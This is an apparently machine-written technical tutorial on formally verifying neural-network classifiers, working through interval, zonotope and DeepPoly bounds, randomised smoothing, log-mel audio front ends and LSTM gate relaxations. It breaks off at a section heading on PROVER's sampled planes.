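# Verifying neural networks that classify audio and text

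## What a verifier proves about an image classifier, and how

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Training sets the weights inside the function from labelled examples, so nobody writes down what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Such a classifier can be very accurate on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can often make it misclassify a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

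Attacking a network can reveal that it is brittle, but a failed attack proves little, since a cleverer one may succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had withstood earlier ones. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given set changes the network's decision. Most verifiers were developed for image classifiers, and people who verify classifiers of speech, other audio and text adapt the same method.

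### Local robustness

Write s(x, k) for the score that the network gives to class k on input x, and suppose that the network puts the image x in class y. Write ‖x′ − x‖∞ for the largest difference between x′ and x in any single pixel, and choose a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if the following holds:

> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class k other than y, s(x′, y) > s(x′, k).

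The perturbation set is the set of inputs x′ that this statement covers. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the set contains every picture made by independently lightening or darkening each pixel of x by up to 0.1.

The property is local because it concerns one image and its neighbours, so a proof for one photograph of a cat does not cover another photograph. Researchers therefore run the verifier on a sample of test images and report the certified share, the percentage for which the proof succeeds. This percentage depends on which images are in the denominator. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and the verifier proves robustness for 45 of those, the certified share is 45% of all inputs and 50% of the correctly classified ones. Researchers usually leave misclassified images out of the numerator, since a network can be robust around an image it misclassifies.

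The choice of ε also matters. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a result for a negligible ε is little evidence of the network's real robustness, while a large ε makes the set include pictures that the network would be right to classify differently. The distance measure matters too. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a handwritten 7 with one small white dot added to the black background. Under the largest-difference measure, the dotted picture is at distance 1 from the original, and a perturbation set of that radius also contains the all-black and all-white images. The Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences) is also 1, but a Euclidean ball of radius 1 allows large changes to only a few pixels.

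Running the network on every member of the perturbation set is infeasible because there are too many to test. Each image in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, point out that allowing only two values per pixel yields 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 230 digits.

### Enclosing every input at once

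Abstract interpretation avoids this by computing with whole sets of inputs. Cousot and Cousot introduced it in 1977 to analyze ordinary programs, and *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to image networks with up to 53,000 neurons. The verifier encloses the perturbation set in a shape that a computer can store, pushes that shape through the network one layer at a time, and inspects the final shape. The family of shapes it uses is called the abstract domain.

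For the set defined above the enclosure costs nothing. Each pixel ranges over its own interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and the perturbation set is exactly the box that these intervals form. (A Euclidean ball is round, and any box around it contains extra points.)

Pushing the shape through the network requires a rule for each kind of layer. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants; the convolutions in image networks are a special case. Affine layers are separated by a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer's rule, called its abstract transformer, takes an input shape and returns an output shape. The output shape must contain every value the layer can produce from a point in the input shape, though it may contain other values too. If every rule meets this requirement,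 the final shape contains the scores of every image in the perturbation set.

For each rival class k, the verifier then computes a lower bound on s(x′, y) − s(x′, k) over the final shape. If every bound is above zero, local robustness holds.

A verifier built like this is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved. But it is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true property, because the final shape may contain scores that no real input produces. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four points in the plane, (0,1), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2), and the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The claim to prove is that the first output is never below −2, which is true because its smallest value on the four points is −1. The tightest box around the points, however, includes the corner (0,3), where the first output is −3, so the box can't prove the claim. A tilted parallel-sided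 shape around the same points gives a lower bound of −2, which is just enough, and a general polygon gives −1.

A failed proof does not supply an attack, which is a concrete input that receives the wrong class. The network may be fragile at that image, or the enclosure may have been too loose. The annual competition for these tools scores counterexamples and inconclusive results separately. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

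Several of the competing tools use branch and bound to reduce the number of "unknown" results. When the enclosure is too loose, the tool splits the problem, either by cutting the input box into smaller boxes or by treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. Within each case that ReLU is linear and adds no looseness. Given enough time, this search can settle every question about a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases, so some questions are still open when the time limit is reached. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2025, combines branch and bound with linear bounds like DeepPoly's, which are described below.

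A proof may not hold on a real computer, because the mathematics treats weights and pixels as real numbers, while computers round. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified as robust over the real numbers turned out not to be robust when their bit-level behaviour was considered. Carefully built verifiers round their bounds outwards to allow for this. The rules for each layer also need checking, since one faulty rule undermines every proof that uses it. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses this problem.

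### Intervals and zonotopes

The simplest abstract domain stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes these pairs through the network. When two neurons are added, IBP adds their lower bounds and adds their upper bounds. When a neuron is multiplied by a constant, IBP multiplies both bounds and swaps them if the constant is negative. It applies a ReLU to both bounds. This takes little more work than running the network twice.

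Intervals don't record how neurons depend on one another. For example, if y = x − x and x is between 0 and 1, y is always 0. Interval arithmetic computes the range of x as [0, 1] and that of −x as [−1, 0], then adds them to get [−1, 1], because its addition rule treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. Milder versions of this error occur throughout real networks. Each neuron in one layer feeds many neurons in the next, whose outputs are combined again in the layer after that, so the excess width accumulates with depth.

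A zonotope fixes this by writing each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, which neurons can share. Each noise term can take any value between −1 and 1. The variable x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a noise term. Then −x is −0.5 − 0.5e, and the sum of the two is exactly 0. The representation is exact for affine layers, since a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form.

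The verifier can represent a ReLU exactly when the interval from l to u that encloses its input lies wholly on one side of zero. The output equals the input if the interval is above zero, and is 0 if it is below. If the interval straddles zero, the function has a kink that no single zonotope expression can follow, so the verifier replaces the function with a relaxation, which consists of linear lower and upper bounds that enclose it over the range. The zonotope rule that Albarghouthi presents uses two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The output becomes λ times the input expression, plus η + ηe′, where η = u(1 − λ)/2 and e′ is a new noise term that covers the gap between the lines. For an input e between −1 and 1, this gives 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e′. The lowest value of that expression is −0.5, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the plain interval [0, 1] gives a better lower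 bound for this neuron.

In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier built on this domain that also handles the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh and accounts for rounding. They reported 97% verification accuracy on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.1, with an average run time of 133 seconds.

### DeepPoly and back-substitution

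The year after, Singh and colleagues introduced DeepPoly, which serves the same purpose by a different method. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper numeric bound, as in the interval domain, and a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. For an affine neuron, both linear bounds equal the weighted sum. For a ReLU whose input z has bounds l < 0 < u, the upper linear bound is the line joining the two ends of the graph over that interval, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower linear bound is either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two bounds.

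Using both lower bounds at once would be tighter, but if a later neuron adds up p such outputs, there are 2ᵖ ways to combine their lower bounds. Keeping only one lower and one upper bound for each output keeps the analysis tractable.

The verifier computes numerical bounds by back-substitution. To get an upper bound on a neuron's value, it starts with the neuron's linear upper bound and replaces each earlier neuron with that neuron's linear upper bound if its coefficient is positive, or its linear lower bound if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only input pixels remain. The maximum of the resulting linear expression over the perturbation set has a closed form, which *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives for a family of distance measures. For the largest-difference measure, the maximum is the expression's value at the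 original image plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Singh and colleagues work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two input pixels, p and q, each anywhere between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

> a = max(0, p + q) and b = max(0, p − q).

Both p + q and p − q range over [−2, 2], so a and b each range over [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic adds the upper ends to bound a + b by 4. But a reaches 2 only when q = 1 and b reaches 2 only when q = −1, which cannot both happen. DeepPoly has the linear bounds a ≤ 0.5(p + q) + 1 and b ≤ 0.5(p − q) + 1. Adding them cancels the pixel q and gives a + b ≤ p + 2. Since p is at most 1, DeepPoly's bound is 3, which is still above the true maximum of 2.

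The rest of the network computes d = max(0, a + b) and c = max(0, a − b), and the scores of the two classes are d + c + 1 and c. Robustness requires the first score to exceed the second everywhere. If the verifier bounds the two scores separately, even back-substitution gives only [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−1, 5.5] for the difference, which includes negative values, so the proof fails. If the verifier instead treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes backwards from there, c cancels just as x did in x − x, leaving d + 1. The difference then lies in [1, 4], which is always positive, so the verifier has proved the network robust.

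The table compares the domains. The intervals and zonotope columns follow from the rules above, with the zonotope rule applied at every ReLU.

| Quantity | Intervals | Zonotopes | DeepPoly | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| First score minus second | [−1, 7] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

Both relational domains prove the property here, the zonotope by a thin margin, but intervals do not. Results can be quite different for networks trained with interval bounds in mind, so this toy example shows where precision comes from but does not rank the domains for every network.

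Back-substitution is the main bottleneck of the analysis, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), which describes it as a greedy, approximate way of solving a linear program. The computation for a single neuron grows with the number of layers times the square of the widest layer's size. Users can trade precision for speed by stopping the substitution some layers short of the input. DeepPoly is nonetheless among the most widely used domains of its kind, according to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025). *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that it is exact on affine steps, which are also frequent in speech processing, but loses precision on nonlinear ones, such as the gates of a recurrent network.

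### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a statistical method that uses no layer rules. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, whose answer at x is the class f returns most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns the leading class with probability at least p₁ under this noise and every other class with probability at most p₂, g gives the same answer everywhere within Euclidean distance R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from many noisy copies of the input, and the certificate holds with a high probability that the user chooses in advance. Because the method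 needs no knowledge of what happens inside f, it could handle full-size ImageNet photographs in 2019, and Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% on them at radius 0.5. The guarantee applies only to g, and each answer of g requires many runs of f, whereas an abstract-interpretation proof covers the original network and involves no sampling.

### What images make easy

The verification described so far relies on the network reading raw pixel values, as it does in these experiments. The box that describes lighter and darker pixels is therefore the same box that enters the first layer. Many audio classifiers instead apply several preprocessing steps, some of them nonlinear, to the recorded waveform before it reaches the network.

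Images also have a fixed size. An MNIST digit is always 784 numbers, and every member of its perturbation set passes through the same neurons, so the verifier can lay out all its bounds beforehand. Recordings differ in length, and a recurrent network applies the same layer at each time step, so errors in the bounds carry over from one step to the next. Adding a word to a sentence changes the number of inputs. Many text classifiers also use attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The rules above were made for affine and ReLU layers, which do not include this operation.

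Pixel values are nearly continuous. Image files store brightness in finite steps, and the box also contains all the values in between. A proof for the whole box still covers every storable image in it, and the extra images are ordinary pictures with slightly different shades. Words differ from pixel values because there is usually no word between two others. A language model represents each word by a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and most points in a box around that vector don't correspond to any word. This is one part of the embedding gap.

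The last convenience is that a small numerical change to an image leaves it looking the same. The verifier doesn't prove this, but it is why people care about what the verifier proves about numbers. It is a fair assumption for small ε, but an image can also stay recognizable after a large numerical change. Turning a digit by a few degrees leaves it readable, yet can change some of its pixels from black to white, far beyond any reasonable ε. Singh and colleagues had to describe rotations separately and verify them over many small ranges of angle. With images, one can at least look at the darkest and lightest versions in the perturbation set and judge whether the label still fits.

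## From waveform to features: bounding the audio preprocessing

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that track the air pressure at regular intervals. At the common rate of 16 kHz, one second of speech is 16,000 samples. Most speech classifiers take as input a much shorter list of features, which a program called the front end computes from the samples. The features describe how much energy the sound has in each of a few frequency bands from moment to moment. They are usually log-mel features or a close relative. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) traces their use through prominent systems for checking a speaker's identity.

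An attacker usually can't change the features directly, but can play a sound near the microphone or submit an altered audio file. The front end then computes the features from that audio. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) maps the stages at which a perturbation can enter, including the analogue sound and the digital recording, and argues that evaluating the whole pipeline gives a more realistic picture of robustness than evaluating the model alone. The perturbation set of interest is therefore usually a set of waveforms, and a proof about it has to cover the signal processing as well as the network.

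Ryou, Chen and colleagues present a verifier called PROVER in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. It extends DeepPoly to bound both the audio preprocessing and the gates of a recurrent network, which raise separate problems.

### The log-mel pipeline

The front end first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) uses frames of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, that start 10 milliseconds apart, so most samples fall in two or three frames. Pre-emphasis then replaces each sample sⱼ with sⱼ − 0.97sⱼ₋₁, which weakens the strong low frequencies of speech relative to the high ones. Windowing multiplies the samples of each frame by a bell-shaped curve so that the frame fades in and out. The Hamming window, w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2πn/N), is 0.08 at the edges of the frame and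 1 in the middle.

A Fourier transform then splits the frame into frequencies. For each frequency, it returns a complex number whose real and imaginary parts are weighted sums of the samples. Squaring the two parts and adding them gives the energy at that frequency. Mel filters then pool these energies into bands. Each filter is a triangle of weights that gives one frequency the most weight and its neighbours less. The filters are closer together at low frequencies, where human hearing distinguishes pitch more finely. Finally, the front end takes the logarithm of each band's energy. In PROVER's experiment on spoken digits, these steps turn a frame of 256 samples into ten features.

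Some systems, including the keyword spotter above, apply a discrete cosine transform to the logarithms and feed the result to the network. The transform is one more set of weighted sums, so it needs no new bounds.

### Two matrices, a square and a logarithm

Only the squaring and the logarithm are nonlinear. Ryou and colleagues use this to regroup the pipeline into four stages. Let S be the matrix of samples, with one frame in each row. Then

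> Y = S·M₁
>
> Θ = Y ⊙ Y (square every entry)
>
> E = Θ·M₂
>
> X = log E (take the logarithm of every entry)

The matrix M₁ combines pre-emphasis, the window and the Fourier transform, and the verifier can compute it once in advance. It has separate columns for real and imaginary parts, which avoids complex numbers. M₂ adds the squares of these parts together and applies the mel filters.

DeepPoly represents both matrix stages exactly, so only the square and the logarithm can loosen the bounds. This is convenient because front ends differ a good deal. Changing the frame length or the number of filters changes the matrix entries, but the two relaxations stay the same.

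An exact stage can still widen the ranges a great deal. If every sample may change by up to ε, an entry of Y may change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its column of M₁. For a frame of 256 samples with a Hamming window, leaving pre-emphasis aside, this is about 88ε at a typical frequency. An attacker can reach that limit only by fitting the whole perturbation to that one frequency, so no single perturbation can reach the limit at every frequency. Separate intervals for the entries of Y don't capture this constraint, but DeepPoly's linear bounds do.

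### The square

Suppose an entry x of Y lies between l and u. The relaxation of x² that leaves the smallest area between its two lines is

> lower line: (l + u)x − ((l + u)/2)²
>
> upper line: (l + u)x − lu

For x between l and u, the upper bound on x² is the line joining the two ends of the curve, and the lower bound is the tangent at the midpoint. The two lines are parallel, and the vertical gap between them is ((u − l)/2)², which depends only on the width of the range. For x between 1 and 3, x² lies between 4x − 4 and 4x − 3. At x = 2, where the true value is 4, the bounds are 4 and 5.

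The midpoint tangent would be a good enough lower bound on the square for most purposes, but the next nonlinear stage is a logarithm, which is undefined for zero and negative numbers. Although x² is never negative, the tangent can fall below zero. When x ranges from l to u and both are positive, this happens if u is more than 3l. For x between 1 and 4, the tangent is 5x − 6.25, which is −1.25 at x = 1. For x between 1 and 3, where u is exactly 3l, the tangent is 4x − 4, which is 0 at x = 1.

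PROVER avoids the problem by choosing a different tangent in such cases. It takes the one that equals a small threshold δ at the end of the range nearest zero:

> lower line: 2tx − t², with t = l + √(l² − δ)

The experiments use δ = 10⁻⁵, which leaves some room for rounding errors. Since δ is small, t is almost 2l. For x between 1 and 4, the lower line becomes roughly 4x − 4, which stays non-negative but is looser at the upper end. At x = 4 it gives 12, compared with 13.75 for the midpoint tangent and 16 for the true square. The mirror image of this rule applies to negative ranges.

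PROVER uses the horizontal line at 0 when the range has zero in its interior, because no other line stays under the curve without going negative. It also uses this line when the range ends within √δ of zero.

### The logarithm and nearly silent bands

The logarithm bends the other way, so the chord now lies below the curve and the tangent above it. For a band energy x between l and u, with l > 0, PROVER uses

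> lower line: log l + log(u/l)·(x − l)/(u − l)
>
> upper line: 2x/(l + u) − 1 + log((l + u)/2)

For x between 1 and 3, the lower line bounding ln x is about 0.549x − 0.549, and the upper line is about 0.5x − 0.307. At x = 2, the lower line gives 0.549, and the upper line touches the curve at the true value of 0.693.

The paper makes a small mistake in describing the upper line as parallel to the lower one, as it is for the square. Its formula correctly gives the tangent, which has a different slope. A line parallel to the lower one through the same midpoint would give 0.638 at x = 1.9, below the logarithm's value of 0.642, so it would cut through the curve and make the verifier unsound.

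In a quiet band, the lower line can drop very far, because its value at the left end is log l, which falls without limit as l approaches zero. Suppose a band's energy comes from a single entry of Y, with value 1 in the clean recording. If the perturbation can move that entry by 0.1, the energy stays between 0.81 and 1.21 and its logarithm between −0.21 and 0.19. If it can move the entry by 0.9, the energy can fall to 0.01 and the logarithm to −4.6. If it can move the entry by 1, it can reduce the energy to zero, and the feature has no lower bound.

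The lower bound on a band's energy is 0 when every entry that feeds its filter has zero in its range, which means roughly that everything in the band is as quiet as the perturbation. The lower line for the logarithm then has no finite value. Pauses can produce such bands, and so can the zeros with which a front end pads a short recording. A zero lower bound on a single squared entry does not cause this problem, because the real part of a loud frequency may pass through zero while its imaginary part is large, and the filter adds the squares of both. Ryou and colleagues do not explain how PROVER handles bands whose lower bound is 0.

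Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm avoids this problem, and the same two lines still apply after the shift. But the feature's range can still be very wide. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, complete silence gives a feature of −11.5, while a band energy of 1 gives about 0.

### Measuring the perturbation in decibels

A fixed ε means little for audio, since turning up the volume changes every sample. PROVER therefore measures the perturbation relative to the recording. If δⱼ is now the change to sample sⱼ, its relative level is

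> 20·log₁₀(max|δⱼ| / max|sⱼ|) decibels (dB).

A more negative number means a quieter perturbation, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. At −80 dB no sample may change by more than one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak, and at −90 dB by no more than about one part in 31,600. For a given recording, the decibel level fixes ε, and the perturbation set is again a box. Going from −90 to −80 dB multiplies ε by about 3.2 and the gap between the midpoint tangent and the chord of the squaring function by 10, because that gap is proportional to the square of the interval's width.

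The measure compares the perturbation's peak with the signal's peak, so the same ε applies during the loudest vowel and the pause after it. A perturbation that is tiny relative to the word can therefore be as loud as everything else in a quiet frame.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses decibels differently. It expresses the ratio of the whole waveform's Euclidean norm to the certified radius, so a larger positive number means a smaller perturbation. The paper reports the same median radius, 0.007996, for one-second spoken commands and five-second environmental sounds, but relative levels of 83.98 and 90.97 dB. The whole difference comes from clip length. All recordings are scaled to the same average power, so a clip five times as long has five times the energy, which adds 7 dB. PROVER's peak measure would not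 reflect this added energy, and figures on the two scales are not directly comparable.

### What the linear bounds are worth

A frame of two samples shows where the linear bounds help. The first sample, p, lies between 2 and 3, and the second, q, lies between 0 and 1. The Fourier transform of this frame consists of p + q and p − q, and a single filter adds their squares. The energy is therefore 2p² + 2q², which lies between 8 and 20.

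Interval arithmetic squares the ranges [2, 4] and [1, 3] separately and adds the results. With the linear bounds, the squares are at most 6(p + q) − 8 and 4(p − q) − 3. Their sum is 10p + 2q − 11, which is at most 21 because most of the dependence on q cancels. The lower linear bounds add up to 10p + 2q − 13, which is at least 7.

| Method | Energy | Logarithm of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [5, 25] | [1.61, 3.22] |
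| Linear bounds | [7, 21] | [1.95, 3.04] |
| True range | [8, 20] | [2.08, 3.00] |

Ryou and colleagues measured the effect on a real classifier of spoken digits. They ran PROVER twice on the first 100 recordings that the network classified correctly, once with its linear bounds for the square and the logarithm and once with plain intervals instead. They used the simpler version of PROVER, which does not refine its bounds for the recurrent gates.

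| Perturbation | Certified share with linear bounds | Certified share with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

Both shares are of correctly classified inputs. The two runs used the same network and recordings, so the lost proofs are entirely due to looser bounds. At −80 dB, the network is robust on at least 50 recordings for which interval bounds fail to prove it. The loss could be quite different elsewhere, since this is one network with ten mel filters on an easy vocabulary, but it is large enough here that treating the front end as a minor preliminary would be a mistake.

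*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, a verifier that also measures speech perturbations in decibels and includes the square and the logarithm in the proof. It improves on earlier work in how it handles the recurrent network's gates.

### Starting from the features

A simpler option is to leave out the front end and perturb the features directly. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) does this with star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the noise terms. One network in the paper uses the centroid and slope of the mel spectrum over time to distinguish white, pink and brown noise. Two others classify recordings of Japanese vowels from 12 linear prediction coefficients per time step, which are another way to summarize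 a short stretch of speech. During verification, the features can vary by 50% to 90% of their mean, either at one time step or at all of them.

These percentages can't be meaningfully compared with one part in ten thousand without accounting for the front end, even though they are far larger numerically. The proof doesn't establish how loud a sound would have to be to shift the spectral centroid by half its mean. It may take a loud sound during a strong vowel but only a very faint one in near silence.

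A box of features may not match the features that nearby waveforms produce. It can contain combinations that no recording produces, since neighbouring frames share samples and their features cannot vary independently. The verifier may then fail because of an input that could never occur. The box can also omit features that a faint sound produces. In the quiet band above, a change of 0.9 in one entry of Y moved the feature by 4.6, so a box that allows the feature to move by 1 does not cover that change. Park and colleagues note that a Euclidean ball of features likewise does not translate into a ball of waveforms, because log-mel features are nonlinear and can't be inverted.

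One can fix the omission by computing, for each feature, an interval that contains every value the allowed waveforms can produce, and then verifying the network on the resulting box. But PROVER does this when intervals replace its linear bounds, and the drop from 70% to 20% gives an idea of how much is lost.

Feature proofs are well suited to cases when the attacker can alter the features after extraction, or when two versions of a front end compute slightly different values. They are also easier to run with a general-purpose tool. Pal and Johnson extended one such tool, NNV, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version. That version adds variable-length time series and video but no audio benchmark, and its list of supported activation functions includes neither the square nor the logarithm.

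The choice also affects the statistical certificates of randomised smoothing. Park and colleagues added noise of the same nominal strength, σ = 0.02, either to the waveform or to the log-mel features. On environmental sounds, they certified 68.42% of all test clips with feature noise and 65.53% with waveform noise. On spoken commands, they certified 91.59% with feature noise and 92.10% with waveform noise. The higher figure for feature noise on environmental sounds is not a reason to prefer it, because the two percentages concern different perturbations, and 0.02 in a feature is not the same amount of change as 0.02 in a sample. The difference is also smaller than the ±2.95 points they report for the waveform figure.

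### Starting from the waveform

Some networks read the waveform directly. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* describes one-dimensional convolutional networks whose layers replace the Fourier transform and the mel filters. A verifier can pass the box of samples to the first layer as it would a box of pixels, and if the layers are convolutions and ReLUs, the existing rules cover them. The difficulty is then in the network itself, which has thousands of inputs per second of sound and must learn from data the transformations that M₁ and M₂ supplied.

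Randomised smoothing can add noise to the waveform without needing bounds on the front end. Park and colleagues do this with a classifier that takes a waveform and computes log-mel features internally. The certificate applies to the classifier together with any processing that follows the noise, so one still has to decide what that processing includes. When they clipped the noisy waveform to between −1 and 1, the certified share of all spoken-command test recordings at σ = 0.0025 fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. Much of this drop probably comes from clipping the speech itself, because the reported decibel figures imply that the recordings had a root-mean-square level of about 1, so their peaks would be cut off even without noise.

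Volume normalisation is harder for abstract interpretation because it divides every sample by a number that depends on all the samples, and neither of PROVER's two relaxations covers such a division. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues avoid the issue by computing the gain once from the clean recording and keeping it fixed, whereas a deployed system would recompute it for the altered recording. When they did recompute the root-mean-square level after adding noise at σ = 0.0025, the effective perturbation changed in size by less than 0.002%, so the simplification appears harmless for changes this small. The same is not guaranteed for peak normalisation, where a single sample sets the gain for the whole recording.

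## Bounding the gates of a recurrent network over time

After the front end, a speech classifier has one list of features for each frame. The classifiers that PROVER and DeepPrism verify read these lists in order with a recurrent network. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that carries forward what it has read so far. At every time step it computes a new hidden state from the current frame and the previous hidden state, using the same weights each time. The simplest kind, a vanilla RNN, computes

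> hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the frame at step t, and W, U and b come from training. After the last frame, an affine layer turns the final hidden state into class scores.

A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every frame, so it can process recordings of any length. Because the length of a particular recording is known, a verifier can unroll the network by writing out one copy of the update per frame. It then treats the chain of copies as a deep network whose inputs enter at different depths. Back-substitution starts at the scores and goes back through the copies, from the last frame to the first.

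### The LSTM cell

Vanilla RNNs tend to lose information from early frames. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) therefore adds a second vector, the cell state c, and gates that control what enters and leaves it:

> fₜ = σ(W₁·xₜ + U₁·hₜ₋₁ + b₁) (forget gate)
>
> iₜ = σ(W₂·xₜ + U₂·hₜ₋₁ + b₂) (input gate)
>
> oₜ = σ(W₃·xₜ + U₃·hₜ₋₁ + b₃) (output gate)
>
> gₜ = tanh(W₄·xₜ + U₄·hₜ₋₁ + b₄) (candidate)
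>
> cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
>
> hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A forget gate of 0.9 keeps 90% of the stored value. The input gate sets how much of the candidate the cell adds to the stored value, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes to the rest of the network.

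The weighted sums inside the gates are affine, so zonotopes and DeepPoly represent them exactly. Sigmoid and tanh are functions of one variable, for which DeepZ already had bounds. Multiplication is the new difficulty. Each LSTM unit computes three products per step. One has the form σ(x)·y, where y is the old cell state, and two have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). PROVER's classifier of spoken digits has 64 units across two layers, and an average recording has 14.7 frames, so about 2,800 products each need a lower and an upper bound.

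### From lines to planes

A verifier can enclose a ReLU between two lines. The graph of a product of two varying quantities is a surface, so the verifier has to enclose it between two planes over a rectangle of possible inputs.

At every point, the surface σ(x)·y bends upwards in one direction and downwards in another, like a saddle. The surface σ(x)·tanh(y) is also neither convex nor concave over a general rectangle. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that the best plane under such a surface has no closed form. Finding it means solving for six unknowns at once: the three coefficients of the plane, the two coordinates of a point on the surface, and a multiplier for the constraint that the plane stays below.

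The verifier can always bound the surface with two horizontal planes, one at its highest value and one at its lowest. This is the interval method, which loses precision. The verifiers below differ mainly in how they search for tilted planes that fit the surface more closely.

### POPQORN and Cert-RNN

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented *POPQORN* as the first verifier for LSTMs with a guarantee. For each product, it sets up a constrained optimisation problem and searches for the bounding planes by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting their coefficients to improve the fit. It then carries linear bounds back from the output to the input, as DeepPoly does.

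POPQORN reports a radius, the largest ε at which its proof succeeds, instead of a yes or no. No formula gives this radius, because the planes depend on the ranges of the gates, which depend on ε. POPQORN therefore uses binary search, raising ε when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails.

Two years later, *Cert-RNN*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, replaced the search for planes with formulas. Cert-RNN uses zonotopes, so its upper and lower planes must be parallel, and the gap between them becomes a new noise term. Its rule for tanh is a one-dimensional example. Over the range −1 to 1, the older DeepZ rule uses the slope of the curve at its flatter end, 0.42, and needs a noise term of size 0.34. Cert-RNN uses the slope of the line joining the two ends, 0.76, and moves that line up and down until it touches the curve, which reduces the noise term to 0.08.

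For the product, one could first relax the sigmoid, then the tanh, and then multiply the results. If two factors x and y each lie between 1 and 3, the multiplication step gives

> 2x + 2y − 5 ≤ x·y ≤ 2x + 2y − 3.

This is sound but loose, since the lower plane equals −1 when both factors are 1. Du and colleagues count three sources of error in this approach, one for each relaxation, and treat it only as a coarse version. Their main version bounds σ(x)·tanh(y) and σ(x)·y directly. It uses nine sets of formulas for the first and three for the second, depending on the position of the rectangle.

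They compared the two verifiers on handwritten digits stored as sequences of line segments. The radii are averages over correctly classified inputs.

| Network | POPQORN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN radius | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, 2 layers of 32 units | 0.0084 | 0.13 | 0.0157 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, 1 layer of 32 units | 0.0152 | 46.78 | 0.0187 | 2.66 |
| LSTM, 7 layers of 32 units | 0.0054 | 1,522.77 | 0.0056 | 90.99 |

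On LSTMs the formulas save a great deal of time, but they improve the radius by only 23% for the smallest network and by about 4% for the largest. On vanilla RNNs, which have no products, Cert-RNN is the slower of the two and gains much more precision. (The "layers" are probably time steps, because the paper's diagram of an LSTM labels successive steps as layers.)

Both verifiers also lose precision at the last step because their test, as printed, bounds the score of the correct class and the score of each other class separately. PROVER, like DeepPoly, bounds the difference between the two scores.

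### PROVER's sampled planes

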